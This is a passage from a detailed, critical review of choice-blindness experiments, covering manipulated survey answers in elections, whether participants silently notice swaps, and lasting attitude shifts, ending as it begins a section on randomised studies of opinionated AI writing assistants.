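| Sweden, street | 113 | 6.8 answers, to favour the other coalition | 22% | 10% switched coalition and 19% became undecided |
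| Argentina, street | 56 | Enough of 12 answers to favour the other candidate | 40% | Nobody switched |
| Argentina, web | 2,472 | 2 answers, just past the midpoint | 45% | 5% changed (3.9% in the control group) |
| United States, street | 69 | 8.5 answers, towards the middle | 12% | No clear effect on competence ratings |
| United States, online | 405 | 5 answers, towards the middle | 41% | No clear effect on preference |

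The American experiments were not really a test of whether the Swedish effect on voting carries over to general ratings of candidates, although Strandberg's thesis concludes from them that it does not. A score in the middle gives nobody a reason to vote for the other side, and the researchers asked the New York participants about their vote only after revealing the trick. The Argentine street experiment is much closer to the Swedish one, so its different result needs more explanation.

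Chance is an unlikely explanation for finding no one ready to switch among 56 Argentines. If one in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the probability of this result would be about 0.3%. But the Swedish rate is based on about 11 people, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5%. The probability would then be about 6%, which is small but not negligible.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked about voting. The Swedish participants answered on a line, which could show a slight loss of certainty, and almost a fifth of them ended up undecided. The Argentine participants had to choose a candidate or say they would cast a blank or contested ballot. Some may have become less sure of Scioli or Macri without giving a different answer. This could explain why the Argentine study recorded nobody becoming undecided, but it doesn't explain why nobody switched.

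The detection rate was 40% in Argentina, nearly double the 22% in Sweden, though Rieznik and colleagues describe the rates as very similar. Fewer false answers went undetected in Argentina, which may have made the final score less convincing. That can't fully explain why participants kept their voting intentions, because even those who accepted answers wholly consistent with voting for the other candidate did not switch.

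The difference between paper and screen can't explain it either, since the Argentine street experiment produced no more switching than the web version. But the medium may well affect whether people accept the altered answers. Americans corrected 12% of the changes on paper and 41% online. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people readily believe a website has saved an answer wrongly, but don't expect marks on paper to change. However, the online participants were also told to check their answers, didn't have to defend each one aloud, and took part closer to election day. Strandberg notes in his thesis that the team has not systematically studied any of these factors.

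The size of the alterations explains the web result better than the street result. Moving two answers just past the midpoint, as in the web experiment, is a much weaker manipulation than altering about seven, as in Sweden. The web participants also had to trust the algorithm's result, while the Swedes counted the answers themselves. In the Argentine street experiment, however, the experimenter added up a full set of answers with an overlay much like the Swedish one. Rieznik and colleagues give no average for how many answers the magicians altered or how far they moved them, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

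The difference in party systems could matter. Sweden's two coalitions had published platforms, from which Hall and colleagues took their statements, so a Swede whose answers matched the other coalition's platform had learned something fairly specific about whom to vote for. Argentina's main parties each contained left-wing and right-wing factions, and the candidates had no detailed programmes, so Rieznik and colleagues chose statements that divided supporters and critics of the outgoing president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. An Argentine could more easily think that her answers about the government did not settle the choice between Scioli and Macri. She may also have voted for one of them already, because the experiment took place between the two rounds of the election.

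Sweden and Argentina differ in many other ways, so data from only these two countries cannot show whether these explanations are right. Hall, in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, a report to the foundation that funded his research, describes experiments with over 6,000 people around elections in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Sweden in 2017 and 2018. Critics had suggested that choice blindness in politics might depend on an unusually conciliatory Swedish culture, but Hall reports that it was very common in all four countries. This result is about altered answers, and he reports nothing about votes.

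Another possibility is that participants accepted alterations mainly on issues that had little to do with their vote. The Argentine web data support this possibility, because each camp was least likely to accept alterations to the opinions closest to its reasons for supporting a candidate. Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand which issues decide their vote and then altering those answers. Hall and colleagues suggest a version of this to strengthen the effect.

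### From altered answers to votes

Like the moral survey, these experiments provide good evidence that researchers can manufacture endorsement of an answer. The Swedish experiment also provides fair evidence that they can manufacture voting intentions, since the same people stated their intention before and after, and the control group barely moved. But it measured intentions marked on a line, not actual votes. The researchers had to reveal the trick before participants left, so nobody went to the polls still believing the false score, and no one knows how many of the 11 or so switchers would have voted for the other side.

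Many people accepted the answers and the score but still would not change their vote. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a voter may care more about trust, leadership or loyalty than about petrol taxes. Some Swedes, like some Argentines, dismissed the score, saying that the survey left out what mattered most to them. Hall and colleagues say they cannot know whether this was a real reason or a rationalisation. If it was real, the trick had not altered the basis of these people's votes. Otherwise, they were confabulating to defend their old vote as readily as they had just done to defend someone else's answers.

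Washington Monthly's *How Persuadable Are Voters* (2013) called the Swedish result striking but questioned whether the trick had a real-world counterpart. Nobody is likely to paste false ratings over a voter's questionnaire outside an experiment, but millions of people use websites that compare their opinions with party positions and recommend a match. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that advice from one such website during the 2024 British general election shifted people's party preferences and affected how they voted. Users know they are getting advice, so an honest recommendation does not manufacture their endorsement.

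Dolan (2025), in *Are online quizzes secretly changing your vote*, reports an experiment in which slanted quiz results swayed American voters' preferences, even though the quiz did not alter anyone's answers. This makes it harder to say what moved the Swedish participants, who saw false answers and a false score together. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show some people their real answers with a false score, and others false answers with no score.

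## Whether people notice the swap and keep silent

The detection rates in all these experiments depend on participants saying that something is wrong. Suppose a participant notices that the photograph is the wrong one, assumes she pointed carelessly, and explains why she chose it anyway. The experimenter records her as choice blind, just like someone who noticed nothing. If many participants do this, choice blindness mostly reflects what people tell experimenters, and people keep track of their own choices much better than the Lund experiments seem to show.

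Moore and Haggard raised the possibility in 2006 that people notice the swap and keep silent, but for a long time the evidence was only indirect. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, using two computer experiments at the University of Tübingen. They concluded that participants often notice swaps but hesitate to mention them, and that this casts doubt on "the general validity" of choice blindness.

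### Eight swaps and a surprise memory test

In the first experiment, 41 people were shown 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On 16 of the trials, they also rated the picture and their confidence, looked at their choice again for five seconds, and then explained it aloud. On eight of those 16, the computer instead showed them the photograph they had rejected. Nobody had told them to watch for errors.

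An eye tracker measured participants' pupils during the five seconds. Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the researchers hoped to detect when participants noticed the swap but did not mention it.

After the last trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and then told them about the swaps. Participants filled in a questionnaire and had to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order. They had not known this test was coming.

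The second experiment was closer to the original face experiment. Twenty-three people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white, again with eight swaps.

| | Colour photographs (328 swaps) | Faces (184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on the spot | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out in the memory test | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |

The first two rows overlap, because people could object to a swap and also pick it out later.

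In the memory test for the photographs, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, almost the same as the 86% they picked out among those they had. On average, they wrongly picked fewer than one unswapped pair each, so they were not just guessing. Only ten of the 41 participants said anything about the first swap, but 31 identified it afterwards. Another ten reported none of the eight swaps, yet did as well on the test as everyone else.

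With faces, participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments, leaving out a few trials with ambiguous remarks, and estimate that participants had noticed 135 of 206 unreported swaps, or 66%. But the two results are very different, at 115 of 138 for the photographs and 20 of 68 for the faces. The combined figure is closer to the photograph result because that experiment had more participants.

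### Why participants said nothing

The questionnaire asked people why they had kept quiet and let them give several reasons. In the photograph experiment, 13 people who had reported at least one swap answered this question. Eleven said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected an error in the experiment. Of the ten who never reported a swap, nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

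Politeness explains only some of this silence. A person who thinks she pressed the wrong key still knows which photograph she preferred, but she sees no reason to mention it because she blames herself. Others waited until they felt sure. One participant spoke up at the sixth swap and explained that she had sometimes thought she had chosen the other picture but had not been certain until then. In both experiments, people became more likely to object as the swaps went on.

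Eight of the ten participants who never reported a swap said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. One was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and exclaimed that this was not the chosen picture, but then justified it anyway. Grassi and colleagues describe such people as confabulating, but confabulation has to be sincere, and someone who knows she didn't choose a picture is only playing along when she justifies it.

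In the original face experiment, raters could not tell explanations of swapped faces from ordinary ones, which seemed to show that participants meant what they said. But if people can invent reasons for a picture they know they rejected, a fluent explanation is not good evidence that they missed the swap. The transcripts from the moral survey have the same weakness, although arguing against one's own view of surveillance takes more pretence than praising a photograph one rejected.

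### How much the memory test and the pupils prove

Participants took the memory test after learning about the trick. Someone who remembered choosing one photograph and giving reasons for the other could have worked out that the computer had swapped them, even if she missed the swap at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Before the researchers revealed the swaps in the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 participants had said that some pictures were not the ones they had chosen. Another seven gave no recorded answer. Most participants had therefore noticed at least some swaps, but how many swaps they noticed is uncertain, because only the memory test covers each silent swap separately.

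In the face experiment, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Afterwards, all 22 who answered the question said that they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues suggest that many had thought the swaps were part of the experiment and so not worth mentioning. Social pressure can keep people quiet about a swap, but it may also have led some to claim falsely afterwards that they had noticed, because they did not want to look foolish.

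The memory test can also miss swaps that people noticed. Participants picked out only 53% of the face swaps they had openly reported, presumably because unfamiliar faces in black and white are easy to forget. If they remembered silently noticed swaps equally well, and picked swaps they had missed about as often as they wrongly picked unswapped pairs (9%), then they noticed a little under half of the unreported swaps. That would leave about a fifth of all face swaps unnoticed. This estimate is rough, since people may remember a swap better after talking about it, but it is a fairer summary of the face experiment than the 29% or the combined 66%.

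The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In both experiments, participants' pupils were wider on average after a swap than after an unaltered choice, including when they said nothing. Using pupil size alone, the researchers could tell swapped trials from unaltered ones 65% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces. But when they used it to predict whether the participant had reported a swap, they were right 51% of the time with photographs and 46% with faces, no better than guessing.

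Grassi and colleagues take the similarity between reported and unreported swaps as a sign that participants noticed both. However, the same pattern would appear if pupils widened automatically at a mismatch, whether or not the person became aware of it. Separating these explanations would require many swaps that participants had definitely missed. The photograph experiment provided only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, in which the participant had neither reported the swap nor picked it out later. Pupils widened less than half as much on those trials as on reported swaps. That fits the idea that widening depends on noticing, but 16 trials are too few to rely on.

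In the face experiment, participants' pupils widened as much after swaps they neither reported nor remembered as after swaps they reported. They may have noticed the unreported swaps and then forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to something they never became aware of. In an earlier eye-tracking study, Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, which they attributed to mental effort without awareness. Argentine participants' lower confidence in altered political answers is ambiguous in the same way.

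### Whether the objection applies to moral and political answers

The Tübingen participants had little at stake. In the photograph experiment, they were guessing which picture other people had rated higher, not stating their own taste. Someone who lets a wrong photograph pass may not care, and some participants said the two pictures were so similar that they had picked one almost at random. Indifference is a weaker explanation for why people would knowingly defend the opposite of their view on surveillance.

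Participants also saw far more swaps than the two or three per person in the earlier experiments. Each swap gives people another chance to become suspicious, and once they know that the computer shows wrong pictures, they can spot the next one more easily. The high overall detection rate with photographs is therefore weak evidence about a survey with one or two reversals. The first swap is a better comparison. 24% of participants objected to it at the time, but 76% picked it out later.

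Hall and colleagues took people's surprise at the end of the moral survey as a sign that few had noticed the swap and kept quiet. This is weak evidence, because someone who kept quiet thinking they had misread a question would also be surprised to learn that the statement had changed.

A stronger argument is that later reports in the moral survey added little, raising the share of corrected reversals only from 41% to 47%. With the Tübingen photographs, the total rose from 56% to 92%. If most of the Swedes in the survey had kept silent out of politeness, more of them should have spoken up once the experimenter admitted the trick. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Swedes did not take a memory test, but it suggests that silent noticing was less common in the moral survey. The Swedish voter who was relieved at the debriefing must also have believed her false score.

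The gap between the swaps people report on the spot and those they report afterwards varies a lot, even between experiments by the same researchers. Sauerland and colleagues found that German teenagers reported far more swaps afterwards than on the spot. In the team's second experiment, younger children who chose between toys reported about 51% of the swaps at once and 53% to 54% afterwards. Unreported detection is clearly common in some settings, but researchers can't use a single rate to correct for it in all of them.

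Grassi and colleagues also point out that a good magic trick gives people a reason to believe the false answer. If the photograph in a participant's hand is not the one she chose, then either her memory is wrong or the photograph has changed by itself. A sensible person may well decide that her memory is wrong. She then accepts the photograph because she sincerely believes she chose it, not out of politeness, even though she noticed a mismatch. In the moral survey, participants' own marks on the page gave them a similar reason to believe the false answer.

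Other experiments show that people can accept a false answer and still remember the true one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable 20 women looked on a ten-point scale. They then moved three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of these changes. Shortly afterwards, the researchers told them some ratings had been false and asked for the original ones. Participants gave the false rating as their own in only 3% of the trials. Accepting the false rating had not replaced their memory of the real one, though this doesn't prove they had noticed the change earlier.

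People may also accept a swapped choice and go on defending the original. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports an experiment that swapped the financial choices of 100 people, who detected at most 37% of the swaps. Where participants did not detect a swap, 62% of their responses kept to the initial preference and only 20% implied a significant change of preference, unlike in the moral survey. So someone who accepts a swap may have adopted the new answer, or may have failed to take it in and still be talking about the old one. Raters who compare AI responses show similar traces of their original choices.

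### What makes people more likely to detect a swap

If participants usually noticed swaps and kept quiet, telling them to look for swaps should bring detection close to 100%. In his doctoral thesis at Lund, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback about their choices even when he told them to detect it. This finding is direct evidence that people do miss some swaps, and it contradicts what Johansson and colleagues confidently predicted in 2005.

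#### A guided interview about the choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether help made people more likely to notice the swap. They repeated the face experiment with 30 French students, with three swaps each. After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual. After the other, she left the photograph face down and first interviewed the participant about how they had made the choice.

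The interview lasted between 17 and 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the participant to return in his mind to the moment when he first saw the two faces and to describe what he did next. If he said he had looked at the eyes, she asked whether he had also seen the rest of the face. She avoided asking why, because that can lead people to construct a justification. Some people described laying one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper. The participant turned over the photograph only after the interview.

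Participants caught 80% of the swaps that followed an interview (20 of 25) and 33% of the others (16 of 48), counting every kind of detection. Most of the gap came from detections that emerged later, as the on-the-spot rates were 32% and 10%. The 80% includes a few people who said they had noticed nothing but picked out the swapped face at the end. The rates are 68% and 19% if we count only people who objected at once or who readily identified the face around the time the experimenter revealed the trick.

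The result supports both sides of the argument about silence. Nine people in the interview condition said nothing when they turned over the wrong photograph but identified it without hesitation later, so unreported detection was common. But the interview also raised the total number of detections, which it could hardly have done if everybody had noticed the swaps all along. Without the interview, two thirds of the swaps went undetected even after the debriefing. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that these participants had not called to mind the face they chose, though they had not forgotten it.

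The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that she could not have revealed this, because she never suggested anything about the faces. They also argue that using a second person would have changed the trick. She might still have conveyed through her manner that the photograph was worth checking. Spending half an hour on one face also makes it easier to recognise, which would inflate the number of later reports.

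They also go too far in treating the high detection rate as strong support for people's accounts of how they chose. Detecting a swap requires remembering a face, and someone can correctly remember choosing the woman with earrings but still be wrong about why he chose her.

#### An experimenter who seems incompetent

A participant who trusts the experimenter has good reason to doubt herself when a picture looks wrong. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken this trust. In their first experiment, 77 students in Chile chose between faces on a computer and justified each choice by clicking a button, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card". The researchers swapped the faces on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth trials.

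After the eighth trial, most participants saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor came to fix the problem. With some participants he was confident and skilled, and with others he admitted he did not really know how to deal with such errors. A control group saw no error message.

Before the interruption, 11% to 15% of each group detected the first swap. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent experimenter detected it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

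In a second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and praised or criticised the laboratory in the waiting room. Five of the 20 people who had heard criticism detected the first swap, but none of the 21 who had heard praise did. An online version with 442 people used only a welcome message that made the researchers sound experienced or inexperienced, and had a smaller effect on the first swap. In both experiments, the effect had faded by the later swaps.

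Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a vague sense of error, which they report only if it is strong enough. A weaker sense may be enough when they expect mistakes, or when pointing one out has fewer downsides for them. The researchers think that their cues worked mainly by changing what people expected, but they could not rule out that the cues also reduced the downsides of speaking up. In the second and third experiments, people with low expectations of the researchers also reported slightly more swaps where there were none. This suggests that they had become more willing to object, not better at seeing the difference.

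The results with the button count against the view that politeness explains most of the silence. Participants could correct the computer with a single click, without accusing anybody, but fewer than one in six did so on the first swap. Even with the incompetent experimenter, participants left more than half of the swaps unreported. Marchant and colleagues add that people who score high on compliance, or on wanting to make a good impression, have consistently been no more prone to choice blindness, though Grassi and colleagues call those findings mixed.

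#### Autistic and non-autistic participants

Another way to test the social explanation is to study people who are less likely to go along with others. Some research suggests that autistic people conform less. In one experiment, an adviser's wrong answers about a visual illusion influenced non-autistic children over 12 but not autistic children. If choice blindness comes from social pressure, autistic people should report more swaps.

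*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) found no such difference. Eighteen autistic and 32 non-autistic adults chose between faces on a computer in 25 trials, five of which included a swap. They explained each choice by ticking boxes. One box read "I did not intend to choose this face", and the researcher pointed it out beforehand. On average, neither group detected more than two of the five swaps.

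In the paper's abstract, Remington and colleagues conclude that social demands do not influence choice blindness. This is too strong for such a small sample. Both groups detected so few swaps that a difference between them would have been hard to see, as the researchers note. They also did not measure whether their autistic participants were less susceptible to social pressure. And because everyone answered by ticking boxes, there may have been little pressure to resist. In a summary on their research centre's website, Remington and colleagues say more cautiously that choice blindness does not seem to be "solely" social.

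### What silence means for an endorsement

The evidence suggests that some people miss the swap, while others notice it and say nothing, or notice something odd and decide the mistake must be theirs. The proportions depend on the material, the number of swaps and how much participants trust the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues are right that researchers cannot treat every unreported swap as a failure of self-knowledge. But they go too far in concluding that their results suggest "no failure of detection", because their participants neither reported nor remembered a quarter of the face swaps.

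Whether a participant missed the swap or noticed it and kept silent makes little difference to an observer who has only the participant's words. A woman who defends a photograph out of politeness gives the same false account as one who believes she chose it. If anything, silence from people who noticed gives the observer another reason for doubt, since people will apparently argue for an answer they know is not theirs when they think the task calls for it.

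What we should conclude about the woman depends a great deal on whether she noticed the swap. If she did, she still knows what she preferred. If she took it for part of the experiment, her endorsement is not fully manufactured, because she suspects that somebody is interfering with her answers and she is only pretending to agree. She would probably give her real preference if asked again in a way that made it easy to disagree. Asking again is less likely to help someone who missed the swap, although the French interviews suggest that even she may be able to recover her original choice if she thinks back to it before seeing the false one.

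People who only pretend to prefer an answer have little reason to favour it later. So if people who accepted a false answer still favour it after the experimenter has gone, politeness is a poor explanation for why they accepted it.

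## Whether an accepted answer changes later attitudes

Accepting a false answer may be a momentary mistake, or it may change what a person prefers. Researchers have tested this by asking people the same questions again with unaltered materials. If a person shown the same two faces returns to her first choice, she was only misled about one answer. If she picks the face she once rejected, without being told what she said before, her preference has changed. Researchers found clear changes after a few minutes. After a week, changes in political opinions had shrunk but not disappeared. In the one experiment that followed preferences for faces over a longer period, the changes had gone after about two weeks.

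### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people, most of them students, again swapping three of 15 choices. After each explanation, participants rated the attractiveness of the face in their hand and then of the other one. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

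After an ordinary trial, participants picked the same face the second time in 93% of cases, compared with 57% after a swap. They kept to their original choice in 82.5% of the swaps they had detected, counting later reports. After undetected swaps they did so in only 44% of cases, so they more often picked the face they had turned down earlier in the session.

The final ratings also shifted. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the other one when there had been no swap, and 0.2 points above it after a swap. Most of the change came from higher ratings of the rejected face.

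Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more, but Chen and Risen showed that the usual experiment would produce this result even if choosing had no effect. A choice is one more sign of what a person already liked, so her ratings tend to agree with it. They found the same pattern when participants made the choice after both sets of ratings, too late to influence them. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face a participant believes she chose.

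People also tend to like things more after seeing them for longer, and a swap gives them more time with the rejected face. Johansson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, which had no ratings. Twenty people went through the card trick, and their consistency fell from 83% after ordinary trials to 62% after swaps. Another 20 held one of the faces for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. Their consistency was 88% if they had held the chosen face and 78% if they had held the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism. But each percentage comes from only 60 choices, so the difference between a fall of 22 points and one of 10 could also be due to chance, and exposure may have contributed something.

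In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) criticised the order of the ratings. Participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Anyone who gave the first face a higher number to save effort would therefore seem to have changed preference, and might have repeated those numbers at the end. This objection to the ratings is fair, but it doesn't explain the second experiment, in which people switched faces without having rated any.

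In Taya and colleagues' own experiment, 32 people in Singapore chose one face from each of 20 pairs on a computer and typed reasons for ten of the choices, five of which the computer had swapped. About six minutes later they rated each face individually, in random order. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online an average of 16 days later.

The researchers measured how much more attractive each person found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of that person's ratings:

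| Type of choice | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explained, not swapped | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Not explained | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained after a swap | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, a swap weakened people's preference for the face they had chosen but, on average, did not reverse it. Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference. Neither effect was visible after two weeks. A sample of 25 could miss a small lasting effect, but the three averages had become almost identical.

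It is less clear from this experiment whether detecting a swap protects people. Among the 12 participants who reported at least one swap on the spot, the average preference for the original face was 0.52 after reported swaps and 0.22 after unreported ones. Johansson and colleagues' results would suggest a difference in this direction, but with only 60 trials it could easily be due to chance. Participants may also have noticed many of the swaps they did not report at the time. They reported 17% of swaps on the spot, yet three quarters of participants had mentioned a problem by the time they answered a general question at the end.

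### Political opinions a week later

A preference between two strangers has little to keep it from changing in either direction. A political opinion is connected to other opinions and comes up again in the news and in conversation. This could make the opinion harder to change, or make it revert more quickly after a change.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether an accepted answer changes later attitudes in a 2018 paper, with 140 people at Lund University, and repeated the experiment with another 232. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, including one that the state should take over responsibility for schools from local government. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, and participants could press a button to change any answer. All participants had to read each statement aloud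 and say what their rating meant, and half also had to explain their reasons.

A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper questionnaire that mixed the same statements with new ones. They filled in another about a week after the first session (6.3 days on average in the first experiment and 6.8 in the second). The researchers revealed the trick only then, so participants spent the week believing that the altered answers were their own.

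Participants corrected 48% of the alterations in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how often their later answers were on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones.

| Answers | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
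| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of the alterations, because people accept alterations more readily when their opinion is weak, and weak opinions are more likely to cross the midpoint anyway. Comparing all the altered answers, accepted or not, with the unaltered ones is safer because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. In the first experiment, about 26% of altered answers were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. In the second, the figures were about 27% and 17%. So altering an answer once, on a tablet, left roughly one more opinion in eight on the opposite side a week later.

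The average shift declined in the same way. On a 100 mm scale, altered answers had moved 12 to 13 mm further towards the false side than unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 5 to 7 mm further after a week. Participants restated their unaltered answers very accurately both times, so they were not answering at random.

People corrected more alterations if they had been more confident in the opinion or had scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When they accepted an alteration, their confidence made little difference to how far their opinion shifted. Political involvement, left-right position and test scores did not predict the size of the shift either.

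#### Whether giving reasons made the shift larger

Strandberg and colleagues found larger shifts in the group that had to give reasons. Their estimates from both experiments combined imply that, after a few minutes, accepted answers had moved about 20 mm if participants had only read them out and about 30 mm if they had explained them. A week later, the shifts were about 10 mm and 20 mm, so the difference between the groups remained.

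Part of this gap may arise because the two groups differed in who accepted the alterations. Participants who had to give reasons corrected about 55% of the alterations, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference may be chance, but looking for an argument may also have helped some people notice that the answer was wrong. Those who still accepted it would then be people with weaker opinions, who shift more easily. If the additional people who accepted alterations in the other group shifted as little as people who made corrections, that would account for about a third of the gap.

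Across all altered answers, accepted or not, having to give reasons increased the shift by only about 3 mm in each experiment, and neither increase was statistically clear. Asking for reasons seems to have made people less likely to accept the false answer but increased the shift among those who did, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

#### Religious attitudes

McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, applied the method to religion. In three studies, a substantial share of participants accepted and justified reversed answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Their religious attitudes, measured afterwards, moved towards the reversed answers, with an effect of more than one standard deviation. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the reversals. Psychologists might have expected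 some of these beliefs to be among the hardest to move, since many people build much of their lives around them.

### What people remember once they know about the trick

Sagana and colleagues' finding that people rarely gave an altered likeability rating as their own once they knew about the trick seems to contradict these results. Participants recalled their exact rating for 46% of the altered faces, the same proportion as for the unaltered ones. Yet many of them had accepted the alterations shortly before. (The abstract says that they missed nearly 41%, but according to the results they detected 107 of 264, so 41% is the share they caught and they missed about 59%.)

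Strandberg and colleagues asked participants for their current views, and the participants had no reason to doubt the answers they had seen on the tablet. Sagana and colleagues instead asked participants what they had said before, and warned them that some of the ratings on the screen had been false. Someone who hears this warning has good reason to ignore the rating on the screen and try to remember her original one. She can also remember her original answer even if she has since changed her mind.

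The warning did not completely remove the influence of the false ratings. Participants' recollections were off by about half a point on average for altered faces and a quarter of a point for the others, and the errors for altered faces tended to be in the direction of the false rating. The error was small compared with the three-point alteration. It was about the same whether or not the participant had detected the alteration, so detecting a false answer does not always stop it from having some effect.

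No one has yet combined the two designs by telling participants about the trick and then asking for their current opinion instead of their original one. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the trick only after the last questionnaire, so they don't know whether participants would have returned to their old opinions after learning where the new ones came from.

### Why people shift towards the false answer

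Self-perception theory explains the shift as an inference. A participant believes she said that schools should stay with local government, and concludes that this is what she thinks. On this account, an accepted answer should shift her opinion even if nobody asks for reasons, and a corrected one should have little effect. The results fit both predictions. Accepted answers moved about 20 mm in the group that gave no reasons, and corrected answers hardly moved.

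Strandberg and colleagues regard this shift as a reasonable response to odd evidence. When a participant fills in the second questionnaire, she remembers both the answer she gave and the answer she saw on the tablet. If she gives the two memories equal weight, her new answer will fall about halfway between them, which is roughly where participants' answers on the accepted items were after a few minutes. The shift should fade if she forgets the second answer faster than the first, or if her friends and her newspaper keep reinforcing her original view.

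Johansson and colleagues also prefer this theory to cognitive dissonance, mainly because of an early eye-tracking result. People's pupils did not widen after undetected swaps, so they showed no sign of the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. However, Grassi and colleagues found wider pupils after unreported swaps, which weakens this argument.

People may also persuade themselves by giving reasons for an answer. If so, giving reasons should change a person's attitude even when she knows the answer isn't hers. Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*. They asked 145 students three questions about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. One group explained their own answers. A second group explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed to show less avoidance, and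 80% of this group didn't notice. A third group explained similar answers, knowing that they were hypothetical.

A week later, both the deceived group and the group that knew reported less avoidance on those three questions. The researchers found no large difference between the groups, though with 145 people in three groups they could have missed a moderate one. Neither group changed its answers to other questions on the same scale, or to questions about depression and life satisfaction. So people may have changed their answers to the three questions without becoming less avoidant in general.

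Olson and colleagues propose that attitudes change both because people believe the answer is their own and because they explain it. This fits the political experiments, where people's attitudes shifted even when they gave no reasons, and shifted further when they did. It also fits Taya and colleagues' finding that explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference for it.

The evidence on how long people talked gives less support to the self-persuasion account. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, participants spent between 36 and 255 seconds giving reasons, and those who talked longer in support of a false answer did not shift further towards it. But time is a poor measure of how convincing people find their own arguments. Among participants who eventually corrected an answer, those who talked longer shifted slightly towards the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues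 suspect that these participants had begun to argue for it before correcting it, although they may also have taken longer because they were already less sure of their opinion.

Grassi and colleagues suggest that a participant may notice the false answer, decide that she can agree with it and consciously change her mind, then later forget what she first said. This explanation doesn't involve blindness, and the political experiments don't rule it out. The researchers who ran them counted an alteration as corrected only if the participant pressed the button and drew a new mark, so someone who noticed the alteration and decided to go along with it would count as having accepted it.

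However, over the following week many participants moved back towards their old answers, while their unaltered answers hardly changed. This does not fit this account well, because people who had consciously changed their minds should have held their new opinions about as steadily as their other ones, and forgetting the old answers should have made them easier to keep. Some participants may well have changed their minds on purpose, but the usual pattern looks more like a false piece of evidence gradually losing its influence.

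None of these experiments rules out a more social explanation. Even the participants who gave no reasons had told the experimenter aloud whether they agreed with each statement, and some may have repeated the answer a week later to avoid seeming inconsistent. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that giving reasons may act as a public commitment. They also argue that participants had no cue to follow because they believed the answers were their own, but this assumes that participants had not noticed the alterations. Researchers could test the social explanation by measuring the opinions again in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

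How an observer can counter a manufactured endorsement depends on which mechanism matters most. If a person inferred her opinion from a false record, telling her that the record was false should remove most of its effect. If she persuaded herself, she still has the arguments after learning about the trick, and Olson and colleagues' third group changed their answers even though nobody had deceived them. A writing assistant could have a similar effect by helping people build a case for one side, without misreporting anyone's opinion.

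## Randomised experiments with opinionated writing assistants

In the choice-blindness experiments, people had to think of arguments for the false answer themselves, whereas a writing assistant supplies them. To test whether this changes opinions, researchers have randomly assigned people to write with or without an opinionated assistant. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any later difference in opinion comes from either the assistant or chance. In two papers by overlapping teams, people who wrote with an assistant ended up with opinions closer to the assistant's on average, and most of them found its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

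### Opposite assistants for the same question

In the earlier experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, American participants wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a mock Reddit discussion. Of the 1,506 participants, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it. The researchers chose this topic because people have mixed views on it and are willing to think them over.

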